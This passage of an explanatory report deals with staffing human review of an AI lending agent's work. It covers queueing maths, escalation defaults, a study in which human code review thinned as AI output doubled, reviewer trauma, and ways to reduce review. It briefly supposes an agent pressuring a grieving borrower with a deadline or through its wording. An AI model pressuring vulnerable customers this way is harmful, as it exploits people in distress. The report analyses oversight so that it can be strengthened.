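Uneven review times make the wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human attention in firms where AI drafts need checking, shows that using AI for more tasks can lengthen waits by making the reviewer's work less predictable as well as by adding to it. Suppose one escalated case in 11 takes an hour and the rest take five minutes. The average review is still ten minutes, but with five arrivals an hour, the average time to a decision rises from 60 to about 98 minutes. Sharing a queue shortens the wait. In the simple model, the average time to a decision is 33 minutes when two reviewers share ten arrivals an hour, compared with an hour when each has a separate queue with five arrivals an hour.

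A long queue puts pressure on reviewers to read less. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who cuts the average review from ten minutes to eight reduces the average time to a decision from 200 minutes to 33. Everyone sees the queue shrink but not what the reviewer would have noticed in the other two minutes. Reviewers can start reading less without a manager asking them to, and this adds to the loss of attention that comes with many similar requests.

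The queue also determines how often the lender's default takes effect. The lender gives the first reviewer four hours to answer. In the simple model, about 2% of cases take longer than that at five arrivals an hour. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, about 30% do, so a default that staff designed for rare emergencies would become routine. If silence counted as approval, nearly a third of the cases that the rater found doubtful would then go ahead without timely review. If silence blocks the plan, the borrowers in those cases wait for a second reviewer or a manager, who may be just as busy.

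*SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into agents, treats staffing and the criteria for escalation as one decision. Escalation is too slow to work if the expected wait is longer than the time in which somebody can still easily undo the action. When cases arrive faster than people can review them, the framework allows four responses: more staff, narrower criteria for escalation, an outright ban on that type of action, or refusal by default. Narrowing the criteria just leaves more cases without a reviewer unless new evidence shows that those cases are safe, but it is the most tempting response because it costs nothing at first.

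A firm can also limit its reviewers' load directly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed amount of review time in each period, so that a surge lengthens the backlog instead of shortening each review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a firm track the age of its queue, approvals per hour and time spent on each case. When the load exceeds its limit, the firm should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The lender's agent, for example, could stop making new offers on Tuesday afternoon if the queue passes 20 cases. Borrowers would wait longer for an offer, but reviewers would still have ten minutes for each case.

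### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where the load on reviewers doubled. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

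The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
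| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Among pull requests that received comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up mainly by letting changes skip human review.

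The usual measures of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The evidence is too weak to establish that much of the lost review had been unnecessary. A high merge rate means little once approval has become easier, and revert rates miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

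Human review also does not decline to the same extent everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that, throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

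The lender's own figures will probably be even less informative. When a programmer reverts bad code, the software keeps a record, but a borrower who misunderstood a letter may never tell anybody. If the lender tracked only completed plans and complaints, it could lose a large part of its human review without any change in its monthly report. It should also track the share of cases that a person read and the time spent on each.

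### Reviewers who read distressing material

Hardship cases include bereavement, illness and sometimes threats of suicide. Because reviewers see the cases that an agent cannot settle, they may see a higher proportion of hardship cases than staff who handle every kind of case.

Most of the evidence on harm to reviewers comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts on social networks break the rules. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. A single case shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that people who deliberately provoke AI systems into producing harmful material face similar risks. Moderators may see thousands of graphic images or videos a day, so their experience is a poor guide to how often reviewers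 of loan conversations are harmed.

The lender can measure how review affects its own staff. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 moderators anonymously, using standard questionnaires on distress, secondary trauma and wellbeing. It also asked whether they used the company's wellbeing service and whether they worried about confidentiality. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, which can reveal a gradual decline that a single survey would miss. Either method can understate the harm if the people most affected resign, so the lender should also ask those who leave.

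Rotating staff, limiting the number of distressing cases in a shift and paying for counselling are reasonable precautions, but they take time that the lender has to include in its staffing. If the reviewer in the queueing example spends one hour of an eight-hour day away from cases, average capacity falls from 6 to 5.25 cases an hour. With five arrivals an hour, the average time to a decision rises from one hour to about four. Reviewers then have a strong reason to skip the break unless the lender adds staff.

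### Ways to need less review

The lender can reduce the review work by narrowing the agent's permissions. If the agent cannot put an expiry date on an offer, it cannot press a grieving borrower with a Friday deadline, and no reviewer has to catch it. This protects every customer, including those whose cases nobody would have read. It also makes the agent somewhat less useful, because staff would have to set deadlines for the few borrowers who need them. The agent can still apply pressure through its choice of words.

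*Rewriting a rule so that code can settle it* saves time on every case. The lender could have the agent send an approved explanation of interest, credit records and missed payments, with code filling in the figures. Code could confirm that the customer received it, and reviewers would only have to judge whether the agent answered questions and corrected misunderstandings. If that cut a review from ten minutes to six, reading all 10,000 cases would take 1,000 hours instead of 1,667. But a standard text suits some borrowers poorly, and the lender would still have to meet a regulator's requirement to explain adequately.

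A better rater sends reviewers fewer false alarms. If the lender halved its 294 false flags, reviewers would save 24.5 hours a month. Testing the new version on a blind sample of 300 cases takes about 100 hours with two readers, so reviewers would need about four months to save as much time as the test took. Development would add more hours. In the project on oesophageal disease, querying the data and building the automated pipeline took 100 to 120 hours, as long as a clinician would need to read 300 to 480 records by hand.

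Reviewers can still save a lot of time when the task is to extract recorded facts. In the breast cancer study, two physicians using a language model processed 1,734 cases in about 96 hours, or 3.3 minutes each. Judging whether a customer was pressured is harder, and as a rater improves, each remaining error takes longer to find. If the lender's rater missed 20 violations instead of 40, reviewers would spend about 79 hours on passed cases for each missed violation they found.

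A model could instead help reviewers read faster by pointing them to relevant passages, though such help is unsuitable for blind scoring. The lender could test this with the design in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*. Four clinicians each reviewed ten patients by reading the records and ten by correcting a model's extracts, and the researchers compared the speed and accuracy of the two methods.

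The remaining option is not to automate the task. Suppose a staff member takes 40 minutes to handle a hardship case without an agent. With the agent, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, and 5% of cases come back for an hour of repair, so the average is 13 minutes. Automation is worthwhile even if a person reads every case. For borrowers showing signs of vulnerability, the reviewer might need 30 minutes to read the whole history and phone the customer, and a quarter of the cases might come back for repair. The average is then 45 minutes, more than the 40 minutes the agent was supposed to save.

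In that situation, the lender should have staff handle those borrowers from the start. The lender would lose the agent's speed and its availability at night. Staff will also make mistakes, so the lender should sample their work in the same way.
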